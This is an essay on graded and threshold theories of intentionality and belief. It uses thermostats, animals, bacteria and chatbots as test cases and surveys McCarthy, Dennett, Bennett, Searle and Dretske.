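# Graded and Threshold Accounts of Intentionality, and When Belief Talk Is Literal

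## What "literal", "graded" and "threshold" mean in talk of belief

People can say that a person pulling on a jumper believes the room is cold. They can say the same of a dog that moves closer to the radiator, a thermostat that has just switched on the boiler, and a chatbot that recommends more heating after a user types in a reading of 12 degrees. Philosophers of mind disagree about which of these four statements are true, and about whether such a statement can be more or less true. Some hold that having beliefs, or representing anything at all, comes in degrees, from simple devices up to people. Others hold that a system must first meet some condition, and that talk of belief is only a figure of speech for systems that don't meet it.

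Many facts about the person might make the sentence true. She would say that the room is cold if someone asked her, a thermometer reading of 25 degrees would surprise her, and she went to find the jumper because she wanted to be warm. The dog also seeks warmth, but it cannot say anything, and it may have no notion of a room. In one common kind of thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as it cools and closes a switch, and little else happens. Unlike the dog, the chatbot can produce the right sentences and draw conclusions from them, but it has no skin to feel the cold with and no obvious stake in being warm.

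### Intentionality, content and error

The person's belief is about the room. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. Franz Brentano introduced the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere*, with the image of a mind aimed at its objects as a bow is aimed at a target. Intentionality does not mean acting on purpose. An intention to close the window has intentionality, but so do the hope that spring will come and the fear that the pipes will freeze. Words and pictures also have it, insofar as people use them to convey what they think. The printed words "the room is cold" are therefore about a room whoever or whatever produced them. The harder question about the chatbot is whether any of its own states is about the room.

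The content of a belief is what the believer takes to be so, and it sets the conditions under which the belief is correct or mistaken. A belief ascription states that some system believes something, usually with a clause beginning with "that" to give the content. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is "Ava believes that Lionel Jospin is a Socialist". The embedded sentence is true if Jospin, a French politician, is a Socialist. The whole ascription is true if Ava has the belief, even if she is wrong about Jospin. Some ascriptions have no such clause. The encyclopedia's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives "Jack believes what Jill said", and mentions a disputed proposal to analyse "Jack and Jill are seeking water" as a report of the same family. Much everyday talk about animals has this last form, such as "the dog is looking for its ball".

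According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), someone who believes a falsehood has made a mistake, but someone who wants what is not the case has not. This difference between belief and desire is hard to apply across the four subjects. A feverish person who shivers in a warm room and believes it is cold is wrong about the room. If someone holds an ice pack against the thermostat in the same room, the boiler comes on. One could say that the thermostat is mistaken about the room, or that it responded correctly to the temperature of its own sensor, in which case there was nothing about the room for it to get wrong.

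Belief is only one of the states that have intentionality. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define it as the attitude we have when we regard something as true, and a person can have that attitude without thinking about the matter at the time. Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects. On their account, someone typically comes to believe that the room is cold by perceiving it in good conditions, or by inferring it from her other beliefs. If she also wants to be warm and thinks a jumper would help, the belief leads her to intend to fetch one. If she is speaking sincerely, it leads her to say that the room is cold.

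Philosophers disagree about what has to lie behind such a pattern, and *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) describes the main division. Representationalists hold that believing something means having a representation with that content stored in the mind and available for reasoning. Dispositionalists, including Schwitzgebel, hold that it means being disposed to act and react as people who believe that thing characteristically do, whatever internal mechanism is responsible. To judge whether a chatbot believes something, a representationalist needs to know what the system stores and how it uses it, while a dispositionalist needs to know how the system would respond across a wide range of circumstances. Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have conscious feelings, such as surprise, among the relevant dispositions.

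### Literal truth and its substitutes

A belief ascription is literal when it is true in the ordinary sense of its words. A sentence can be worth saying without being literally true. In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) recalls an electrician telling him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. The electrician's advice to give the lightning a more obvious path was sound, but the talk of wanting was metaphor. Similarly, "Sherlock Holmes believes the butler is lying" could be a correct remark about a story even though Holmes doesn't exist. Fictionalists think that ordinary belief ascriptions resemble this kind of storytelling.

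Shorthand is harder to distinguish from literal belief talk because it is often accurate. "The thermostat thinks it's cold" may stand in for a longer statement about a sensor and a set point, which a technician could supply. A chess program may nearly always bring its queen out early, although no line of its code contains that instruction. "It thinks it should get its queen out early" describes the play well, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, most philosophers would not want to say that any existing chess computer literally believes this.

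Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland argue that the everyday conception of the mind is a false theory and that, strictly speaking, not even humans believe anything. People would still talk of belief, as they still talk of the sun going down. A milder view compares beliefs to the equator. It can be true and informative to say that a country lies on the equator, although no line is marked on the ground. An ascription of belief that is true in this way is arguably literal, even if a pattern in the person's behaviour, rather than something in their head, makes it true.

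Scientists also write that neurons predict and that bacteria cooperate. The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that such statements mean exactly what they appear to mean. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2018 book, *Pieces of Mind*, lists the readings she considers: the statements might be nonsense, metaphor, a technical usage, or literal with the same reference as in the human case. Her conclusion is only about meaning, so "neurons predict" could use "predict" in the same sense as when we apply it to a child and still be false.

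The technical reading is the most likely to cause confusion about machines. An engineer who defines a "belief" as any stored value that controls an output can truthfully report that a thermostat has beliefs, but this does not settle whether it has beliefs in the ordinary sense. Figdor, in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, calls such uses "literal but not Literal" and says that anyone who favours this reading must give a principled, non-question-begging reason for saying that the word refers to something different in the non-human case.

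That demand leads to a dispute about who or what sets the ordinary sense. Figdor, in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, argues that people may learn about minds from the human case without it being the standard for every correct ascription. Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a literalist*, replies that Figdor relies on controversial interpretations of scientific modelling, and that her scientific claim, even if right, would not show that psychological words are radically changing in meaning. If the ordinary sense of "believes" already covers whatever resembles people in the relevant respects, research on nonhumans such as dogs or chatbots could show that they have beliefs, but if the sense has to change first, the research gives people at most a reason to change it.

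### Five senses of "degree of belief"

The phrase "degree of belief" has at least five senses. In decision theory it means confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who would pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the heating is off, and nothing otherwise, has a confidence of 0.75 that it is off. This number does not measure the degree to which she is a believer, and may not even measure the degree to which she believes that the heating is off. Some philosophers find it natural to say that a lottery ticket holder can be 99.99 per cent confident of losing and still regard the matter as open, while plainly believing that her son is at school, even though she is less confident of that.

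The phrase can also refer to how many beliefs a system has and how rich they are. Dennett, going along with what he calls a gag, grants a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs. A person has more than anyone could count, and can connect a cold room with the season, the fuel bill and a broken window.

A different measure is how fully a single state plays the role of a particular belief. Schwitzgebel once knew the surname of his college roommate's best friend. As the memory faded, he could still pick the name out from similar ones, but less and less reliably, and his recall weakened until nothing was left. He had as many other beliefs as anyone throughout, and only this one was partial.

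Degrees may instead belong to the ascription of belief. Some theories of vagueness allow a sentence to be true to an intermediate degree. On such a theory, "he believes the friend's name is Guericke" (Schwitzgebel's stand-in for the name) might be half true when he is midway through forgetting the name.

A case may also be borderline, so that the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even to someone who knows all the relevant facts. A man with thinning hair can be borderline bald, and a dog by the radiator might be a borderline case of believing that the room is cold. Someone can call the dog a borderline case without holding that "the dog believes that the room is cold" is partly true, because on some theories of vagueness the sentence has no truth value, and on others it has one that nobody can discover.

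If a system only partly fills the role of a believer, it does not follow that ascribing a belief to it is partly true. A student who earns 60 per cent of the marks has passed if the pass mark is 50 and failed if it is 70, and in neither case is "she passed" 60 per cent true. "Believes" might work like "passed", or like "bald", which comes in degrees. Counting a system's belief-like features cannot settle which.

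### Two thresholds, and scales that begin somewhere

On a graded account, systems have intentionality or beliefs to varying degrees, and no particular degree marks where intentionality or belief begins. On a threshold account, a system has no intentionality, or no beliefs, until it meets a stated condition. Intentionality and belief are given separate thresholds here because the condition for representing anything at all may be much easier to meet than the condition for belief.

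Fred Dretske distinguishes representation from belief in his discussion of certain marine bacteria. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field, and in the northern hemisphere this steers them downward, away from oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. For Dretske, the magnets have the function of indicating where the safe water lies, and that is enough for representation. He thinks belief requires an integrated collection of such systems, acquired partly through associative learning and ready to guide behaviour. He regards how large and rich the collection must be as a question of terminology, so he leaves the exact boundary of belief open.

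Tyler Burge also separates representation and belief, though his condition for representation is stricter. He holds that representation begins with perception, which in his view requires neither concepts nor propositions, the sentence-like contents that a that-clause expresses. An animal could therefore perceive the radiator, accurately or inaccurately, without believing anything. So denying that the dog believes the room is cold doesn't rule out that some state of the dog is about the radiator. Likewise, denying that the chatbot has a belief doesn't settle whether any of its states are about something.

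A threshold is also compatible with degrees. For example, a philosopher can hold that a system without perceptual capacities represents nothing, and that some systems with those capacities represent far more than others. So the observation that people have richer beliefs than dogs is not evidence against a threshold that both pass.

Graded accounts can have a zero too. Dennett considers a lectern that supposedly believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The description fits, but it predicts nothing an observer did not already know, and he takes that as a reason not to count the lectern as a believer. The two kinds of account can therefore agree that the scale has a bottom and differ over what happens just above it. On a graded account, a system can have a minimal sort of belief, just as an object can be a thousandth of a degree above absolute zero. A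 threshold account treats belief more like boiling, where steady heating changes water's state at a particular point. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge accepts that anatomy and physiology show a continuum from an amoeba's sensitivity to light to human vision, but still holds that perception marks a "cut in nature" for psychological explanation.

### The main positions

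Dennett holds that any system is a believer if one can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he calls taking the intentional stance. He thinks thermostats and people differ only in degree, though very greatly. The computer scientist John McCarthy had already discussed the beliefs of thermostats in 1979. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds a unity condition, which requires belief ascriptions to group behaviour that no single mechanical description would group. Teleosemantic theories, such as those of Dretske and Ruth Millikan, explain a state's content by the biological or learned function of the state or of the mechanisms that make and use it. Burge requires perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a property such as size as the same while sensory stimulation changes. Donald Davidson sets a much higher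 bar for belief, requiring both language and the concept of belief. Schwitzgebel compares believing something to having a personality trait, which a person can match closely, hardly at all, or somewhere in between.

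## The thermostat as the smallest case of belief

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) asked when a programmer can properly say that a machine knows or believes something. People who repaired large programs already talked this way. McCarthy chose the thermostat as an example because anyone can understand how it works without mentioning belief, which makes it easier to see what mentioning belief adds. He admitted that he was also provoking readers who thought all such talk about machines was sloppy.

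### Three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribes three possible beliefs to the thermostat, one for each case: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He also ascribes one goal to it, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs.

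In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) uses his own heating system to show why someone might attribute beliefs to a thermostat. When it was too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to turn off the water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. By thinking in terms of belief and trying, he could list possible faults before he knew anything about the valve. He also quotes with approval an electric blanket manufacturer, which warned in its instructions that if the owner puts the control on a radiator, it will "think" the entire room is hot and leave the bed too cold.

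McCarthy grants the thermostat the belief that the room is too cold, but says we need not credit it with the concept of "too cold". An English speaker can recombine the parts of the sentence "the room is too cold" to say that the soup is too cold or the room too small. The thermostat has only a single state, which we label with the whole sentence. McCarthy treats animals the same way. In *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), he writes that someone who says the dog wants to go out has not claimed that the dog can assemble the thought "I want to go out" from its parts.

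This restraint causes some difficulty for McCarthy's own test, which counts an ascription as legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it does about a person. If we learn that a person believes the room is too cold, we learn something about what she will say, what would surprise her and what else she might infer. We learn the position of a switch and roughly what the temperature is from the same ascription to a thermostat. The information overlaps but is hardly the same. McCarthy's policy was to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and he refused in advance to answer objections that a machine must also do something else before it can have any. So he would probably say that the overlap is the belief, and that the rest of what we learn about the person concerns other beliefs and abilities, which the thermostat lacks.

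### What makes a set of beliefs a good one

So far, anyone could invent beliefs for any object. McCarthy thought no general rule could determine a machine's beliefs from the machine and its surroundings, and instead proposed criteria for judging a whole set of ascriptions at once. Let B(s, p) mean that the machine believes the sentence p when in state s. For the thermostat, B is a list that pairs three states with three sentences. McCarthy then defines a predicate β(W, M, B), which means that B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. He calls this definition second-order because β applies to B, which is itself a predicate of states and sentences. "Good" means that the ascribed beliefs are the ones we would expect the machine to have, whether or not they are true.

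For McCarthy, the set of beliefs we ascribe to a machine should contain the obvious consequences of its members and be as consistent as possible. It should change reasonably over time as the machine gains beliefs through inference, observation or communication. If we count some of the beliefs as goals, the machine should do what it believes will achieve them, and the more of its behaviour we can explain this way, the better. Anything the machine asserts should be among its beliefs, unless we have ascribed a goal that involves lying. Sometimes we will want to include beliefs about what it does and doesn't know. If two sets account for the same behaviour and one contains the other, the smaller is better. The best set for a stone is empty, because stones don't change or behave.

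The thermostat meets the criteria that apply to it. Its beliefs don't conflict, they come from observation, and it acts on them to achieve its goal. The criteria about inference and assertion barely apply, because it does no reasoning and sends only commands. McCarthy concedes that ascribing beliefs here has only a modest benefit. He adds that the same three beliefs can be ascribed to thermostats that measure and record the temperature in many different ways.

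On McCarthy's account, a machine has a particular belief only if every reasonably good set of ascriptions includes it. He compares this with solving a cryptogram. A codebreaker rarely proves that a solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. A thermostat does so little that its behaviour is like a very short message. Suppose we give it beliefs about its own sensor instead of the room, and the goal that the sensor should be OK. This set is as consistent and economical as McCarthy's and predicts the same switching. If both sets are reasonably good, "the room is too cold" does not appear in all of them, and by McCarthy's rule the thermostat doesn't believe it. He could reply that β applies to a machine within a world, and that in this world people install thermostats to control rooms. That reply would save the belief about the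 room, but only by relying on facts about the people who installed the device.

### Approximate theories and the number one

McCarthy also held that belief has a meaning only within an approximate theory, which describes some aspects of the world under some conditions and ignores the rest. Such a theory lets us change one thing while keeping others fixed. Suppose that a quantity u depends on x, y and z. When all three are 1, u is 3, and when x is 2 and the others are 1, u is 5. If all three are in fact 1, the statement "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true within the theory. In the world itself, changing x might also change y, and then u might not be 5. McCarthy's everyday example is two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. One thinks he fell because he didn't bend his knees, and the other because he didn't put weight on the downhill ski. They can settle the matter from a film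 because they accept the same theory of skiing, and neither has to imagine an entire alternative world.

On this view, "if it had believed the room was too hot, it would have turned off the heat" can be true of a thermostat even though a physical description of the metal strip includes no belief that someone could alter separately. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, McCarthy (1979) complained of a "Socratic inquisition" that demands a verdict about belief in every possible state of the world. He wrote that our common understanding of the concept does not settle how to extend it beyond the conditions in which the theory works, and that some people wrongly conclude that it is meaningless in its ordinary use too. This is a good defence of belief talk in general, but it helps less with the thermostat, because a critic can say that a thermostat is already outside those conditions.

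McCarthy argues for including the thermostat by analogy with the number system. In his notes he places it "at the 1 level of intentionality or maybe at the 2 level", and compares calling it intentional to admitting 1 or 2 as numbers. If nobody ever had more than one of anything, nobody would need numbers, but a number system that left out 1 would be worse. In his 1983 draft he compares the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. He thought Dennett asked for more structure than an ascription of belief needs, perhaps to convince sceptics, and compared this to starting the number system at 2. He was also not sure that a system with beliefs must always have goals.

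The analogy works if a theory of belief that covers thermostats is simpler or more general than one that leaves them out, just as arithmetic is simpler or more general when it includes zero and one. McCarthy did not yet have such a theory, and described the axioms in his 1979 paper as illustrative. Extending a word also differs from discovering what it already covered. McCarthy remarks that zero began to count as a number only in the eighteenth century. Mathematicians had good reasons for the change, but someone who earlier denied that zero was a number need not have misunderstood the word.

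### Dennett's three stances

Dennett's discussion of the thermostat starts from how people predict what things will do. In what he calls the physical stance, they work from an object's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. It is often easier to take the design stance and assume that the object will behave as its designer intended. Someone can then predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips, though the prediction will fail if the clock has been filled with liquid helium. In the intentional stance, people work out which beliefs and desires the object ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them.

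For Dennett, a believer is anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously". A lectern that stays put because it supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there does not qualify, because the observer chose that belief and desire to fit what everyone already knew it would do. With people, animals and computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict behaviour.

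This reason for excluding the lectern seems to make belief depend on what the observer knows. An engineer can predict a thermostat without crediting it with beliefs. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that Martians might be intelligent enough to predict people in the same way, calculating the closing figures on the stock exchange from the motions of particles. Would people then have beliefs from their own point of view but none from the Martians'?

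Dennett answers that these Martians would be missing a pattern that is really there. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Many other movements, or a different broker, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market, and the Martians miss the pattern if they don't see what all these movements have in common. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest in which a Martian and a human listen to Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

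For Dennett, an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. The patterns in people's behavior are imperfect, because people forget things and contradict themselves. Two interpretations of a person may fit about equally well, and then there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs the person has.

The argument is stronger for the stockbroker than for the thermostat. A Martian who knew the physics of one bimetallic strip would know everything about when it switches. He might miss what it shares with a digital model, the constancy McCarthy noticed, but the design stance captures that too. Both devices turn on the heat when the room is cold because their makers designed them to, and adding that they believe the room is cold yields no further prediction. McCarthy suggested that the intentional stance may itself be an example of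 the design stance. If he was right, it matters less that the thermostat needs only the design stance, although attributing a belief to it still adds little.

### From the water tank to Winnipeg

Dennett agrees that playfully granting the thermostat even half a dozen beliefs credits it with too much, since it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. He therefore strips down their content, so that the thermostat can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K. With different attachments, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its state is about this boiler only because someone attached it to this boiler, and attaching it to something else would change what the state is about.

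He then gives the device more connections, including an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering in the room and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. With some facts about geography, it can work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It can also choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. The device can now derive each belief-like state from other states and use it as a premise in further reasoning.

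These additions reduce the number of ways to interpret the device. The simple mechanism could control the water in a tank as well as the heat in a room. It is much harder to find a water tank that could replace the shivering people, the calendar, the fuel dealer and the draughty windows and leave the whole system working. Dennett explains this in terms of models in the logician's sense, which are assignments of meaning that make the statements of a formal system true. As the structure grows, fewer models fit it equally well, until in practice only one does, though in principle there may always be others. He cites McCarthy's example of a cryptogram, which is less likely to have two unrelated solutions the longer it is.

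The environment also affects which state the enriched device is in. If someone moves the simple thermostat to a tank of water, it carries on as before, whereas the enriched device would register the change and move into a state suited to its new surroundings. Dennett thinks this close fit between device and environment is what people mean when they say that a system represents its environment. On his view, we first find that the intentional stance works on a thing, and then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations because of their role in guiding its behaviour. We don't infer that it has beliefs from representations already found inside it.

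Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" between a simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world around it. People are at the far end of the same scale, and even their thoughts get some of their content from where they are. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, Twin Earth resembles Earth in every noticeable detail, but what people there call water has a different chemistry. A person moved there overnight would not notice, just as the thermostat doesn't register a move from a room to a tank. But a person's surroundings would have to be replaced with a near-perfect copy of the whole planet for the change to go unnoticed. Dennett says the difference is so great that understanding a simple system gives very little basis for understanding a complex one.

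Enriching the thermostat shows that content can become more specific by steps, but not that belief was present at the first step. Each addition rules out some rival interpretations, which is compatible with saying either that the bare thermostat believes very little or that it has no beliefs until enough rivals have been ruled out. Dennett favors the first description because, he argues, no addition stands out as the one that creates belief. This form of argument is discussed separately in "From thermostat to human in small steps: vagueness and the sorites argument".

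In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), Dennett uses the word "sorta" for the low end of the scale, and defends saying that simple systems sorta believe and sorta want things. He compares this with evolution, in which mammals emerged gradually and there was no first mammal. In an autobiographical article in Philosophy Now, he puts quotation marks around the thermostat's "wants" and "belief", and around what a chess computer "knows". The word "sorta" makes his view easier to accept, since few people would deny that a thermostat sorta believes something, but it also makes the view less definite. "The thermostat sorta believes that the room is cold" could mean that the thermostat has a few thin beliefs, or that it has something resembling a belief. On the second reading, the sentence could be literally true even if the thermostat doesn't believe that the room is cold.

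### One mechanism or many

Jonathan Bennett, who counted himself an ally of Dennett, thought the thermostat should not count as a believer at all. Its behaviour does fit the pattern of an explanation by belief and desire, because it "wants" the room warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will achieve this, and closes the switch. A drinks machine doesn't fit even this pattern, since it does nothing in order to get coins. But in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett points out that we can replace "it does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees" with "its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70". The second statement covers all the same behaviour, describes a single mechanism, and mentions no goal. When this is possible, he says, the account in terms of beliefs and desires is false.

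The thermostat therefore fails his unity condition, which an animal that seeks food can meet. The animal may run, dig, swim or keep still, in response to various sights, sounds and smells. In every case, it had evidence that a certain movement would get it food, and it made that movement. A physiologist looking only at stimuli and muscles would have no reason to group these episodes together. Chemical explanations of each episode may go deeper, but they would leave out this pattern and would not support a prediction such as "it will go after that rabbit somehow".

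Bennett tests our intuitions with a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly, apparently because it wants the fly and thinks this is the way to get it. Suppose we then learn that one fairly simple mechanism links the fly's position to the tongue's movement. Bennett expects thoughtful people to react with "Oh, so that's all it was!" and give up the earlier explanation. Donald Davidson took him to mean that a creature could lose its beliefs because a scientist made a discovery. Bennett replied that what matters is whether there is a single mechanism, not whether anyone knows of it. Christopher Peacocke objected that an animal with only one way of catching flies might still do so intentionally. Bennett answered that few people will share that intuition if one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement. If many different clues can prompt the movement, he added, the animal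 meets his condition after all.

The condition comes in degrees. Talk of beliefs is fully justified when thousands of mechanisms lie behind one pattern, and in many intermediate cases Bennett calls it "permissible but not very good". But he writes in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that things can "fall right off the bottom end of the scale", and thermostats do. His account is therefore graded but still excludes some things entirely. It also has a better reason than Dennett's for excluding the lectern, one that doesn't depend on what any observer knows, because a lectern that never moves has no varied behaviour to unify.

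Dennett's enriched thermostat would presumably qualify, since it can find out that the room is cold by sight, hearing or inference, and can respond by lighting the boiler or ordering fuel. So the two philosophers disagree only about the lowest part of the scale, but Bennett has trouble saying where that part ends. If an engineer connects a second sensor to the same switch, we could count two mechanisms or one mechanism with two inputs. Any list of mechanisms can be described as a single mechanism by joining the descriptions with "or", so Bennett needs a principled way to count them. He counts by kinds of sensory input and kinds of movement, allowing small variations within a kind, and judges the sensory kinds by what the animal itself can detect. This helps with a chameleon or a dog but doesn't settle how to count the second sensor. Bennett could accept that, since he never claimed that the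 line was sharp.

### Stich on rationality

Stephen Stich criticised Dennett for a different reason. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the system is rational and believes what it ought to believe, but people constantly ascribe beliefs to one another that no rational agent would have. In one of Stich's examples, a boy selling lemonade gives a customer the wrong change, and ordinary observers readily suppose that he has made a mistake in his sums. If Dennett's strategy works only for ideal reasoners, it seems to define something other than belief as people ordinarily understand it. Even if a thermostat is an intentional system in Dennett's technical sense, that would be no evidence that it believes anything in the ordinary sense.

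Dennett says that we start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as circumstances require. In some cases of confusion or self-deception, he thinks there is no fact about exactly what the person believes. Perhaps nothing settles whether the boy has a false belief about the price, the coin or the subtraction. Stich can accept that and still ask what guides the revisions. We expect a child to slip in subtraction because we know how children, and people generally, go wrong, and we can't learn this from the idea of a perfectly rational agent. Stich suggested that we ascribe beliefs by comparing others with ourselves. Resemblance also comes in degrees, so his suggestion doesn't support a sharp threshold, but it makes the thermostat a much weaker candidate for belief. The thermostat does rather well by the standard of ideal rationality, since it never makes a bad inference, but it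 has almost nothing in common with a human believer.

### Original and derived intentionality

Searle thought the whole approach went wrong at the start. In a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy gave the three from his paper. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argues that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. If a theory implies that thermostats have beliefs, they are a counterexample to it. The study of the mind is meant to find out what distinguishes minds from other things, and a theory that attributes beliefs to a thermostat loses that distinction. Searle adds that real beliefs can be strong or hesitant, anxious or secure, and that nobody can seriously look for these qualities in a thermostat.

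McCarthy replied the same year in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), denying that he ascribes beliefs to all machinery. Telephones, light switches and calculators don't qualify, because ascribing beliefs is useful only where it best expresses what someone knows about a system and where the ascriptions satisfy axioms like those in his earlier paper. Thermostats sometimes qualify. An adult may tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will understand what will happen. McCarthy had already observed that it is hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, though they are more complex than thermostats, so complexity does not determine whether a machine qualifies.

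This answers the charge that everything has beliefs. But Searle asked for a distinction that puts people on one side and thermostats on the other, and McCarthy and Dennett can offer only a very large difference of degree. Whether that is enough depends on how sure we are that a thermostat has no beliefs at all. Searle takes this as a fact that any theory must respect. But people have revised classifications that once seemed as obvious, and a theory that explained a great deal about minds could justify revising this one. Neither McCarthy's criteria nor the intentional stance has yet explained enough to clearly outweigh the intuition.

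Searle also explains why people so naturally talk as if thermostats had beliefs. He thinks they extend their own purposes to their tools, and then speak as if the tools had purposes themselves. A person's belief that the room is cold is about the room whether or not anyone interprets it, so it has original intentionality, which Searle calls intrinsic. The mark for 20 degrees on a dial is about a temperature only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Searle holds that the causal powers of brains produce original intentionality. He argues that running a program is never sufficient for it, and that any artificial system with it would need causal powers equal to the brain's. This makes him a threshold theorist, although he says little about which powers are relevant.

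The water tank example seems to support him, because whether the thermostat's state concerns heat or water depends on what somebody has connected it to. But connecting a device is different from interpreting it. If a builder wired the thermostat to the neighbour's boiler by mistake, then on Dennett's account its state would be about the neighbour's boiler. A weak sort of aboutness would then depend on the actual wiring, not on anyone's opinion.

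Dennett's more radical reply is that human intentionality is derived too. As *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* explains, he holds that a machine has its "beliefs" only because of what its owners want it for, and that animals, including people, have theirs only because of what natural selection shaped them to do. His example is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters and then moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. After the machine has spent years in a Panamanian bar, the quarter counts as the fake, and Dennett thinks only the owners' wishes make this so.

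Bennett objects to the comparison because the owners' current wishes can change what counts as an error for the machine, whereas an animal's evolutionary origins are fixed. He agrees with Dennett that beliefs depend on an animal's relations to its surroundings, but not that they must derive from the purposes of something else, even in the metaphorical sense in which evolution has purposes. People explained one another's behaviour by beliefs for centuries before anyone had thought of natural selection. If an animal eats flies whenever it can and otherwise ignores bark, but snaps at a fly-sized piece of bark, we have grounds for saying that it mistook the bark for a fly without appealing to evolution.

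## Frogs and bacteria: representation as biological function

A frog flicks out its tongue at almost anything small, dark and moving that comes within range. Usually it catches an insect, but it will also snap at a pellet rolled past it, and it is natural to say that it mistook the pellet for food. Bennett thought we could justify such a remark by studying how the animal behaves now. Teleosemantic theories appeal instead to what the frog's visual system, or the mechanism that moves its tongue, did for earlier frogs that led natural selection to preserve it. If this works, what the frog's states are about doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, whereas a thermostat's sensor has the job of detecting cold because someone designed it for that.

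### How a function makes room for error

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it, so it can never misrepresent anything. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. Cats usually cause the state she is in, but this time paper did. If the state represents all its causes, it represents cats or crumpled paper, and she has made no mistake.

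Functions help explain misrepresentation because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so it explains why animals still have hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function. A heart too damaged to pump still has that function, which is why we call it defective. Teleosemantic theories treat misrepresentation as a similar failure.

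Such failures can be common. Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) gives the example of the blink reflex, which may close the eye uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out. Those few successes were enough for natural selection to preserve the reflex. A danger signal could likewise be false far more often than true.

### Dretske's bacterium and the bar magnet

Dretske begins with natural signs. In his strict sense, an event indicates a condition if, in certain background circumstances, the probability of the condition given the event is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door in a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells. If people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels rang them, the sound would no longer indicate a visitor. Indication therefore cannot be false. To allow for misrepresentation, Dretske adds that a state represents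 what it has the function of indicating. For example, part of the visual system could represent the slant of a line by having the function of entering a different state for each slant.

Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", but he conceded that his theory, as he had stated it so far, gave no definite case of error, even in the marine bacteria. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria's internal magnets, called magnetosomes, can lead them up towards the oxygen instead of down, and they die. This would be a mistake if the magnetosomes' function were to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water. But they indicate that direction only by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, and natural selection favoured both. If their function is to indicate the field, they performed it perfectly, because the bar magnet had changed the field.

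Giving the bacterium a second sense would not remove the difficulty. If it could also find safe water by detecting dim light, its state might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light". In 1986 Dretske therefore required that the creature be able to learn any number of new cues to the same thing, so that no fixed list of cues could be what the state represents. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the creature dies. The requirement also seems to rule out error in any perceptual system an animal is born with. By 1988 Dretske apparently required learning only for content that explains what an animal does. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine reliable correlation with biological function fails, but that parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

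### What the user of a signal needs

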